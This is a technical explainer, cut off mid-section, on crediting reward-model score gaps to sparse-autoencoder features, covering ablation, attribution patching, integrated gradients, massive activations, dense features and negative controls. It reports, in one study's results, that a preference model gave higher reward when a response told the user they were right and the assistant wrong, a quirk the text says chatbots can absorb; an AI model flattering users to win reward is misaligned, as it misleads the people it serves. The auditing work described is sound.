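# Negative controls for crediting reward gaps to features inside preference models

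## How is a reward gap credited to features inside a preference model?

A preference model, which most papers call a reward model, is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number instead of text. This number, the reward, estimates how much people would like the response. AI developers use preference models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. Human judges are too slow to grade every answer a chatbot produces in training, so the preference model does the grading. The chatbot learns to produce whatever scores highly, so any quirk in the scoring can end up in the chatbot.

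Suppose a preference model scores one answer well above another answer to the same question. The difference between the two scores is the reward gap, and an auditor would like to know which of the model's internal features produced it. Several methods give every feature a share of the credit and then rank the features, but some features can reach the top whether or not they explain the preference. Negative controls, a tool of laboratory science and epidemiology, are comparisons in which a claimed effect should be absent. If the effect appears anyway, something is wrong with the measurement. How useful these controls are to an auditor depends on how the credit is assigned.

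### Scores that only mean something in pairs

Developers build a preference model by replacing the last component of a language model already trained on large amounts of text. The original component turns the model's internal state into a probability for each of some 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Its replacement, a scalar head, turns the same state into one number. Developers then train the model on prompts with two responses each, one of which people chose over the other.

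The training objective goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. For a prompt x and responses A and B, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives it as

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that people prefer A, a gap of 1 to 73% and a gap of 3 to 95%. Training adjusts the model to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss:

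Loss = − average of log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Both formulas depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the amount added could differ between prompts. Training therefore never fixes a zero point, so a reward of 4.79 means nothing by itself, and comparing the rewards of responses to different prompts is unsafe.

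Units also differ between models. Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models, to measure average gaps of 4.5 to 9.4 points in Skywork, a widely used model, and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM. An effect of half a point would be modest in Skywork but at least five times the average gaps in ArmoRM.

A feature that raises both responses' scores by the same amount contributes nothing to the reward gap, however large its effect on each score.

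### From activations to features

As a language model processes a text, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, the activations. In Skywork the list has 4,096 entries. Each layer adds its own output to the list and passes it on, and this running total is the residual stream. At the last token the scalar head takes a weighted sum of the final list h, with weights w and a constant b:

r = w · h + b

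Single entries of the list seldom have a meaning that a person can name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list in terms that are often easier to read:

activation = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + constant + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction from a large dictionary, and fᵢ measures how strongly that direction is active on the token. A feature is the direction together with its activity. Training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, so a few features account for each token. The last term, ε, is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that this error is 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations for SAEs trained on a small language model, Pythia-70M.

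A modest error in the activations can still matter for the reward. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied SAEs that other researchers had trained on an ordinary Llama model to reward models built on Llama. Passing the activations through the SAE without removing any features changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points in the first ten layers, and erratically in later layers. These figures are for single scores, and part of the shift may cancel when two responses are compared. Still, they show that the method of removing a feature matters. An auditor can subtract fᵢvᵢ from the original activation, which leaves the reconstruction error ε in place. *SteerRM* instead replaces the activation with a reconstruction that lacks the feature. The measured change then includes the effect of the reconstruction error, unless the auditor compares the result with a reconstruction that keeps every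 feature.

### Ablation, attribution patching, integrated gradients

The most direct way to credit a feature is ablation. The auditor scores response A as usual, scores it again with feature i set to zero on every token, and takes the difference. Doing the same for B gives the feature's share of the gap:

Eᵢ(A) = r(A) − r(A without feature i)

Cᵢ = Eᵢ(A) − Eᵢ(B)

A positive Cᵢ means that the feature widens the gap in favour of A. The replacement value can be zero, the feature's average, or its value on a second input. Marks and colleagues use the value on a second input when two sentences differ in one word. Two chatbot answers rarely line up word for word, so zero or the average is usually the practical choice.

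Ablation is exact but slow, because it requires a separate run of the model for every feature on every response. With 32,000 features and 2,000 pairs of responses, that could mean 128 million runs, though an auditor can skip responses on which a feature is inactive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of components and can be prohibitive for the largest models.

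Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. One forward pass gives the activity of every feature, and one backward pass gives every gradient, meaning the rate at which the reward would change if the feature's activity changed slightly. The estimate is their product, summed over the tokens t:

Eᵢ(A) ≈ Σₜ fᵢ(t) × ∂r/∂fᵢ(t)

This linear approximation assumes that the model's output changes at the same rate between the feature's present value and zero as it does at the present value.

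Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error from that assumption to nonlinear steps in the rest of the network, after the component in question. They tested 14 combinations of language model and task, mostly on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For the five most important components, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact measurement and 27th by attribution patching. The method did much better on SAE features, where estimated and exact effects correlated at 0.9996 or higher across roughly 2,500 features in each of two GPT-2 layers. Marks and colleagues also found the estimates accurate for SAE features, except in the earliest layers, where the method underestimates effects.

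When errors occur, they tend to cluster. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the same components were misestimated across prompts. The paper's method measures a small sample exactly and uses the errors in that sample to correct the other estimates. On single prompts in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact checks of the largest estimates. An auditor who ablates only the features at the top of an attribution list will catch those ranked too high but miss those wrongly ranked low. None of these measurements comes from a preference model, so the near-perfect agreement for GPT-2 features is encouraging but does not show that the estimates are accurate in preference models.

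Integrated gradients correct for the straight-line assumption. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so activity times gradient gives x no credit, even though x is the only input. Integrated gradients instead average the gradient along the path from a baseline to the actual value, then multiply that average by the change in x. From 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct credit of 1. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the same reason for using the method inside language models: activity times gradient is small when the gradient is close to zero, no matter how much the component matters. In practice, the average has to be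 approximated with a few steps along the path, and Marks and colleagues use ten.

How to interpret the result depends on what moves along the path. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that if one component moves while the others keep their actual values, the result equals the exact effect of ablating that component, apart from the error due to using finitely many steps. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that if all features move together, the credits add up to the total change in the output, a property they call completeness. In that case, a feature's credit need not match the effect of ablating it.

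In their own example, the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with value 1. Ablation gives each input a credit of 1, because setting either to zero reduces the output to zero, so the credits sum to 2 even though the output is 1. If the function instead returns the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1, ablation credits neither, because the output stays at 1 when either is set to zero. An auditor who removes features one at a time can therefore wrongly conclude that two redundant features have no effect.

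### When the credits add up to the gap

All three methods invite the auditor to write the gap as a sum:

gap = Σᵢ Cᵢ + remainder

The remainder is whatever the feature credits miss. It includes the effects of the reconstruction error ε and of interactions like those just described. With attribution patching, it also includes the error of the straight-line estimate.

The remainder vanishes if the reward is a weighted sum of feature activities and nothing else. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a preference model of this kind, SARM. They train an SAE on the middle layer of a language model, discard all later layers, and put a linear head directly on the features zᵢ at the last token. They then train the early layers and the head's weights on preference data:

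r = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ and therefore gap = Σᵢ wᵢ ( zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B) )

Here, ablating the zᵢ, attribution patching and integrated gradients from a zero baseline all give the same value for every term. There is no reconstruction error term because the head never uses the reconstruction. A feature labelled as harmful advice has a weight of −0.000877, and one labelled as calculations and programming has a weight of +0.000801. An auditor can read off how much each feature adds to a reward gap.

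The labels can be wrong even when the arithmetic is exact. GPT-4o wrote them from sample texts, and the samples for a feature labelled "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line inviting further questions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained SAE encoder with a randomly initialised layer, the model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark fell from 73.6 to 68.4. But a linear head on arbitrary directions would still split the rewards into exact terms.

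For an ordinary preference model, Nadaf approximates the reward as Σᵢ fᵢ (w · vᵢ) plus a constant, so each feature's weight is its alignment with the head. This is nearly exact if the SAE is at the very end of the model. For a feature in a middle layer, the formula leaves out everything that later layers do with the feature.

Nadaf tested how much this matters, using the 64 attention and MLP blocks that make up the layers instead of SAE features. For one pair of responses in each of three categories, Nadaf compared every block's direct contribution to the reward with the effect of swapping its activations between the two responses. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP block made the largest direct contribution, 5.60 points, while swapping the first MLP block's activations had the largest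 effect, 30.31 points. Three pairs per model is thin evidence, and none of it concerns SAE features. Nadaf proposes a different experiment for those, not yet run, to test whether a small number of features account for most of the variation in reward. The result counts against treating a direct contribution as a cause, but not against attribution patching, whose gradients pass through the later layers. Unlike the GPT-2 results, it comes from preference models in use.

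### Smith and Brinkmann's study of a 7B model

In 2024 Logan Riggs Smith and Jannik Brinkmann applied most of these steps to a preference model with about 7 billion parameters, based on the open model GPT-J. The model was trained on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, which contains about 160,000 pairs. They trained SAEs with 32,000 features each on six of its layers. From the dataset they kept the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, which introduces its own bias.

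They first used attribution patching, refined with four steps of integrated gradients, to narrow a layer's 32,000 features to a shortlist of 300. They then ablated those 300 one at a time to measure the actual change in reward, which took about a hundredth of the compute needed to ablate all 32,000. After reading the texts on which the remaining features had the most effect, they wrote new responses to test what each feature responded to.

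Feature 11612 is active on phrases like "I don't know". On one pair, removing it raised the chosen response's reward from 4.79 to 6.02 and didn't change the rejected response's reward, since the feature was inactive there. The gap grew by 1.23 points, which is more than the average gap of 1.04 over the dataset.

The feature explained only part of the low reward for "I don't know". In a test with new prompts, that answer received a reward of −7.19, lower than the rewards for a joke and for the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". Removing the feature raised the reward of every response on which it was active, but a difference remained. Some of that difference was related to punctuation, which also affected the score.

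The same thing happened with other patterns:

- Repeating an earlier answer lowered the reward. Ablating a second feature, active on punctuation after repeated text, closed most of the gap in one example. Averaged over five questions and four paraphrases, a gap remained even after the removal of several more features.
- Web addresses lowered the reward, and ablating the five strongest features for parts of an address did not make up the difference.
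- Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised the reward. Ablating four features brought the score back to that of the plain answer for some wordings only.
- Telling the user that they were right and the assistant wrong raised the reward a good deal. Ablating three features lowered it, though not far enough.

The experiments do not distinguish between several possible explanations. The effect may be spread over many similar features, and Smith and Brinkmann found that the features for web addresses point in similar directions. Some of the effect may be in the reconstruction error. The test responses may also have differed in unintended ways, as they did in punctuation.

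Smith and Brinkmann also report that some of the top features were outlier dimensions (coordinates with values far larger than the rest) or were active on practically everything. They suggest removing these, which may reveal more useful features. This is reasonable for finding ideas, but it leaves a lot untested in an argument about causes. A feature that is always active could still carry part of the preference, and removing it because of its type does not test whether it does. The procedure also relies on someone spotting suspicious features by eye, so less obvious artefacts would stay on the list.

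It is also hard to say whether 1.23 points is unusual for this model. Smith and Brinkmann included responses without the pattern they were studying, and ablation left the rewards of those responses unchanged. This confirms that the feature is selective, but removing a feature from a text on which it is inactive cannot change anything. Judging the size of the effect would require measuring how far the reward moves when one removes another feature that is equally active on the same text and unrelated to the hypothesis.

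### How later methods select features

SARM learns its weights from preference data. Most other methods choose features by comparing their activity in two sets of texts, and the reward often plays no part in the score. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, add up each feature's activity over the chosen responses (h⁺) and over the rejected ones (h⁻), and compute

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

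The constant C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. A feature with a high sᵢ is more active in the responses people chose. The formula cannot show whether the model's reward depends on that feature.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores each feature by the share of preferred responses on which it is active at the last token, minus the share of rejected ones. It keeps the 128 features with the most positive scores and the 128 with the most negative. A feature that is active on every response scores zero and drops out, even if it is much stronger in the preferred ones. *SparseRM* then trains a small network to compute a reward from projections of the raw activation onto the 256 selected features' directions. Such a projection can be large even when the SAE feature is inactive, so the network's inputs are close to the selected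 features but not identical to them.

Comparing high-reward and low-reward texts picks up anything that differs between the two sets. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning texts, and the high-reward texts are also longer. A feature that tracks length or completeness would therefore separate the two sets just as well as one that tracks good reasoning.

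Two methods from 2026 deal with this by making the pairs themselves. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* alters responses while keeping their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing, and ranks features by how much their average activity rises. Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown, a simple formatting language, together with plain-text versions of the same wording. They score each feature by its average increase under Markdown, divided by how much that increase varies between pairs. A feature needs a strong and steady response to formatting to rank high. (*RewardExplainer* (2026) takes another route and explains the gap between two responses by describing behaviours in the text, with no internal features involved.)

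Sun and colleagues also set the ten best features they selected to zero in six existing reward models, then tested the models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs in which style favors the wrong answer. Accuracy on these hard pairs rose by 7.3 points on average. This is causal evidence from preference models, which is stronger than any difference in feature activity. But the features were removed together, through an SAE reconstruction, so the result does not show how much each one contributed.

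## Why do outlier dimensions and always-active features rank so high?

In the comments on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, the post about the 7B model, Smith warned that outlier dimensions and features that fire very often will affect both responses in a comparison, or even most text. Smith advised including baselines that should not be affected. The post does not count or describe these features. Studies of ordinary language models do, and the properties they report explain much of why these features rank so high. Developers build preference models from ordinary language models, so the same structures probably remain in them, though none of the outlier studies below checked.

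### A handful of enormous values

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, on short texts. In a middle layer, the median entry had a magnitude of about 0.2 and the largest about 2,600. At most four of about 40,000 entries were such outliers. As a rule of thumb, the paper calls an entry a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

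The locations of outlier activations hardly change from text to text. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only on the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also has them on punctuation and on words like "and" and "of", with values up to 7,100. Their values are also steady. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

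Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early blocks write these large values into the residual stream. Later blocks add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, so the large values persist through most of the network. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. Whether a token produces a spike depends far more on its position than on which token it is. Over 98% of the vocabulary items in seven models produced a spike when placed first in the text, but they rarely did elsewhere. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same way every time and pushes it towards a direction that a feed-forward (MLP) block then amplifies. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that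 a single coordinate in the input to that block controls whether a token develops a massive activation.

Outlier sizes differ greatly between models. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports values of about −9,057 in Qwen2.5-7B and −300 in LLaMA3.1-8B, the model Skywork was made from. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports a maximum of only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B, against about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Li and Subramani recorded activations at chosen words inside sentences, so they may have missed the start token, where Llama's spike occurs. In the Qwen models, very few directions accounted for 95% of the variance in the middle layers, so any ranking by size or variance would pick those directions first.

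Other coordinates are large on most tokens instead of a few. LLaMA2-7B has ten of these by an older definition, and Sun, Chen and colleagues found that none of the ten coincides with a massive activation. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in the last layer of eight models, counting a coordinate if its median value over 50,000 texts fell in the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38, out of several thousand coordinates. In most of the models, these coordinates push the prediction towards common words such as "the". A preference model doesn't predict words, so it has no obvious use for this effect, and how its training affects these coordinates is an open question.

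### Removal can wreck a model or change nothing

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero in the single layer where they first appear. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five sets of test questions fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of middling values did no harm. But when the researchers replaced each massive activation with its average over many texts, accuracy stayed at 69%, so the model's performance depends on these values being present but hardly at all on how they vary.

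When a feature carries the spike, an auditor's result therefore depends heavily on whether ablation sets the feature to zero or to its average. Setting it to zero would probably change both rewards enormously, and the auditor would then be measuring the gap in a model that no longer works. Setting it to its average would change very little. The average better suits the auditor's question, because a feature that is the same in every text cannot by itself explain why one response scored higher than another.

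The effect of zeroing outliers also depends on where it is done. A feed-forward block in a Llama model multiplies two lists of numbers together and passes the product through a final matrix. When Raman and colleagues zeroed the outliers in the product, the perplexity of LLaMA3.1-8B rose from 6.94 to 7.15, but when they zeroed the outliers just after the final matrix, it rose to 21,601. Replacing the outliers with a mean after the final matrix also failed, but they took that mean over the whole tensor rather than over the usual values at that position.

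Removing last-layer outliers hurts some models much more than others, and the size of the outliers is a poor predictor of the harm. When Macocco and colleagues zeroed 12 coordinates in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 49.2% to 41.8%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1%. OPT-13B had the most extreme outliers, averaging 29 standard deviations above the mean, but their contributions to the output summed to almost zero, and zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

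### Features that fire on almost everything

Many SAE dictionaries contain features that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens, and some contain features active on far more, although training is supposed to keep each feature inactive on most tokens. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists features that fire on more than 90% of tokens. One, labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts", fires on over 96%. If it ranked high in a preference model, an auditor who trusted the label might report that the model rewards talk about the climate. The same paper found a family of features that respond strongly to the special token at the start of every text, where massive activations also occur.

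In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, SAEs learn always-active features because the model's own activations contain something that is present nearly all the time, not because SAE training goes wrong. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, counting a feature as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They took an SAE from a late layer, removed every direction spanned by its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again.

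Most dense features also have a partner that points in the opposite direction. SAE feature activations cannot be negative, so the dictionary uses one feature for each end of a single scale. An auditor who ablates only one of the two removes half the scale.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense features they could explain into six classes:

| Class | What the feature tracks | Test for membership | Where it occurs |
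|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph: before layer 10. Whole text: all layers |
| Context-binding | The current topic of this particular text | Steering moves the continuation to the expected topic in over 75% of the cases where it changes | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions that the output layer almost ignores | Over 20% of the feature's encoder weight in the ten most ignored directions | Last layers |
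| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) | Early layers |
| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction | One pair in most layers, with no clear meaning |

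The evidence for position and meaningful-word features is correlational, while the evidence for context-binding features includes an experiment. Researchers pushed the model along a pair of context-binding features while it continued a text, and a second language model judged which topic the continuation matched. The judge could not decide in 2 to 5% of cases when it had examples from the same text to compare with, and in 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts. These features therefore seem to stand for different things in different texts, so a credit averaged over many prompts would have no single meaning.

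The best causal evidence comes from nullspace features. Ablating one changed the entropy of the model's predictions (how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens) far more than ablating any of 50 random features. Most of that effect vanished when the researchers held the model's normalisation factor fixed, so the feature was acting mainly by changing the scale of everything else.

Two of the six classes, nullspace and alphabet features, need care in a preference model because their tests refer to the matrix that turns activations into next-token probabilities. A preference model replaces that matrix with a scalar head, which may use directions that the matrix ignored. Position features should carry over more easily, because the head uses the activation at the last token, whose position is the combined length of the prompt and the response.

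Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they found, nearly all in one model with one dictionary size. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

### Large on both responses, small in the gap

Attribution patching multiplies a feature's activity by a gradient, so an enormous activity can make up for a tiny gradient. Consider a feature that carries the spike on the first token. Both responses follow the same prompt, and a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The feature's activity f on the first token is therefore identical in the two runs. Only the gradients g can differ, because the later tokens that draw on the first one belong to different responses. The feature's share of the gap is

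C = f × ( g(A) − g(B) )

In an example with invented numbers, a feature's activity f is 300 on both responses, with a gradient of 0.020 for response A and 0.019 for response B. The feature gets a credit of 6.0 on A and 5.7 on B, so 5.7 cancels in the gap and 0.3 remains. A second feature, which responds to a correct explanation, fires once in A, with an activity of 4 and a gradient of 0.1, and never in B. It gets a credit of 0.4 on A, all of which remains in the gap because there is nothing on B to cancel it.

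The spike ranks first by credit on single responses, with fifteen times the credit of the explanation feature, but it ranks below that feature by share of the gap. Taking the difference between the two responses' credits does not remove the errors in those large credits. If the gradient for A is 5% too high, the spike's share of the gap rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and it ranks first again. If the gradient is 5% too low, its share falls to zero. The same errors move the explanation feature's share only between 0.38 and 0.42.

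The remaining 0.3 could also be real, because later tokens attend heavily to the first one and may do so differently in the two responses. The size of the credit does not show whether it is real.

### Small amounts on every token

A feature's credit for a response is the sum of its contributions at each token. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an always-active feature adds 0.01 to the reward on every token. It adds 1.2 to the reward of a 120-token response and 0.8 to that of an 80-token response, so it contributes 0.4 to the gap, entirely because the responses differ in length. A content feature that adds 0.3 once, where the longer response gives the right answer, ranks below it.

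The 0.4 has two possible sources. The preference model may add a little reward for each token, in which case the feature is part of how length affects the score. Or the 0.01 may be a small error in the linear estimate that has the same sign on every token, so it adds up over longer responses. Attribution patching gives 0.4 in both cases. Ablating the feature on all tokens at once would distinguish the two, because it measures the total effect directly. Even then, the auditor would know only that the feature matters, not whether it represents length, punctuation or something else that long answers contain more of.

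Dividing each credit by the number of tokens would give the always-active feature a score of 0.01 on both responses, so it would drop out of the comparison. But if the model really does reward length through this feature, the division would hide a true cause of the reward gap. It would also shrink the content feature's credit to 0.0025 just because the right answer came in a long response.

The same thing happens when an auditor averages over many pairs. Take a feature that adds 0.3 to the gap but fires in only 5% of pairs. Its average credit is 0.015. An always-active feature whose credit is pure noise, 0.05 in size and as often negative as positive, averages zero if the auditor keeps the signs. Many rankings go by absolute size, and there it scores 0.05, more than three times as much as the real effect. (These numbers are invented too.)

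### Normalisation turns every difference up or down

The formula r = w · h + b leaves out a step. In Llama-based models the final list of activations h first passes through a normalisation called RMSNorm. Leaving aside its learned weights, which can be absorbed into w, Sun, Canziani and colleagues write it as

RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of entries and ‖h‖ is the length of the list as a vector. Nadaf also absorbs the final normalisation into the head's weights on paper, while the software keeps it in the actual computation. The shortcut is convenient, but it hides one way of affecting the reward.

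Split h into two parts, s and m, at right angles to each other. Suppose that m is also at right angles to w, so the head takes nothing from it directly. The reward is then

r = √d × (w · s) / √( ‖s‖² + ‖m‖² ) + b

The part m appears only in the denominator. It makes every reward smaller without favouring any response.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ‖s‖ is 30 and ‖m‖ is 40 in both responses, so ‖h‖ is 50. Let b be zero and the rewards be 3.0 for A and 1.5 for B. Removing m shrinks the length from 50 to 30 and multiplies both rewards by 5/3, to 5.0 and 2.5, so the gap widens from 1.5 to 2.5. Ablation gives m a credit of −1.0, two thirds the size of the original gap, as if m raised B's reward relative to A's. This correctly measures the effect of removing m, but m is identical in both responses and so contains no preference between them.

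The attribution methods now disagree. The direct formula, which multiplies a feature's activity by its alignment with the head, gives m a credit of exactly zero. Attribution patching, whose gradient passes through the normalisation, gives −0.96, close to the exact credit of −1.0. That agreement depends on m being moderate in size. If ‖m‖ is 300 and the starting rewards are the same, removing m multiplies the rewards by about ten. The exact credit is then −13.6, but attribution patching gives −1.5, because its straight-line estimate is worst for very large components.

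An auditor can check for this by repeating the ablation with ‖h‖ held at its original value, as Sun, Stolfo and colleagues did for entropy. In the example, the whole effect then disappears. In a real model, each layer also normalises its inputs, so the auditor would have to hold all of those normalisation factors fixed too.

However, an effect through the normalisation is free of preference only when m is the same for both responses. If m were larger in rambling answers than in concise ones, the model would shrink the scores of rambling answers, and m would cause some reward gaps despite being at right angles to the head.

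### Artefact or function?

If all these structures were accidents of training, an auditor could delete them with a clear conscience. Researchers disagree about whether they are.

The best evidence that massive activations are accidental comes from models trained without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. With the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1. Adding an extra normalisation at the output of each block cut the largest activation to 520 and improved perplexity slightly to 9.8. Replacing normalisation with a function that acts on each entry separately gave 153 and 10.0. In both variants, later tokens still attended heavily to the first token. The size of the largest activation also had little to do with quality. Without weight decay, a standard penalty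 on large weights, it grew past 12,000 and the model got slightly worse. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes such outliers to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, rather than to the architecture.

Zeroing the outlier values in a finished model makes its performance collapse. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose that attention heads use these outliers to control how much they change the text's representation. A head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the available tokens, even when none of them is relevant. Tokens with outliers attract much of this attention but pass on very little information, so a head that sends its attention there would leave the representation almost unchanged. When An and colleagues gave models an explicit component for this purpose, the outliers were no longer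 needed, and training converged faster.

A language model ordinarily uses its residual stream both to hold intermediate work and to produce its output. Massive activations may be a makeshift way of keeping something stable in a stream that every layer writes to. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested this explanation directly by giving small language models one stream that layers could write to and erase, and a protected stream that they could only add to. By the end of training, the model produced its output from the protected stream alone. If this explanation were right, the protected stream should have stayed free of massive activations.

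In models with 290 million parameters, the largest coordinate in the protected stream was 7.0 times the median, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. The protected stream's largest coordinate was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on average, and a stronger penalty on writing to that stream raised that ratio to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the model relies on this structure and rebuilds it wherever it reads its answer.

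The result is interesting but provides limited evidence. Each layer fills the protected stream with a transformed copy of the scratch stream, and the transformation initially copies it exactly. The outlier appeared in coordinate 22 of both streams, so the protected stream's outlier may just be a copy. In the standard model of the same size, the leading coordinate was no larger on the first token than elsewhere, so these models do not clearly show the pattern familiar from large ones. A third model, which normalised the queries and keys used in attention, had almost no such concentration and predicted text about equally well. Vemula trained each model only once and acknowledges that all of them are small.

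Much of the disagreement is only apparent, because a model trained with a substitute can do without massive activations even though a model trained in the usual way may depend on them heavily. Raman and colleagues' harmless intervention is harder to explain. It acted inside the feed-forward block and was also supposed to keep the large values out of the residual stream, and it is hard to see why that should be safe if removing them one step later breaks the model. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) adds that the causal link between massive activations and attention depends on the architecture. An auditor examining a particular preference model cannot infer what it computes from how a different model might have been trained.

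### Why a deletion rule is unsafe

A fixed rule based on Smith and Brinkmann's suggestion to remove such features could delete a real cause of a reward gap. The position features in Gemma track how long a text has been running, and a preference model that favours long answers could rely on such a feature. The usual criteria also don't separate features that matter from those that don't. A threshold of 10% of tokens would delete a feature that fires on 11% and keep one that fires on 9%, regardless of their effects. A threshold on size would treat the outliers of OPT-13B, which have almost no effect, like those of the Llama model, which account for seven percentage points of accuracy.

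The rule could also delete the features that developers most hope to find. Smith and Brinkmann mention that many features in their preference model looked like signs of helpfulness, such as staying on topic and using correct grammar. They do not report how often these features fire, but a good answer does both throughout, so a feature that tracks either one could easily be active on most of the answer's tokens.

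## What is a negative control, and what are its counterparts in a preference model?

Sorting features by type cannot show whether they matter. An auditor needs a way to keep suspicious features in the analysis without crediting artefacts. Laboratory scientists handle a similar problem with a negative control, which is a repeat of the experiment in a form where the effect should not occur.

Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology, taking three strategies from the laboratory, according to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a biologist adds an enzyme, dissolved in salt water, to a dish of bacteria, and the bacteria die. The biologist can leave out an essential ingredient by adding only the salt water, or inactivate the active ingredient by boiling the enzyme first. The biologist can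 also check for an impossible effect, such as the death of a strain whose cell walls the enzyme cannot break down. If the bacteria die in any of these tests, something other than the enzyme can kill them, perhaps the salt or dirty equipment, and the original result is only weak evidence that the enzyme did.

A control can also expose a test that is too easy to pass. One common test of a simplified physical model is whether it can predict its own future states. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applied this test to a model that reduces every state to zero, and so retains no information about the system. The model always predicts zero, so its predictions always match its own states. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

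### The flu vaccine that seemed to prevent injuries

Epidemiologists often cannot run experiments, so they compare people who chose a treatment with people who did not. The two groups may have differed from the start. A confounder is something that influences both whether people get the treatment and the outcome. For example, healthy, careful pensioners may be more likely to get a flu vaccine and less likely to end up in hospital. Vaccinated people would then do better even if the vaccine were useless.

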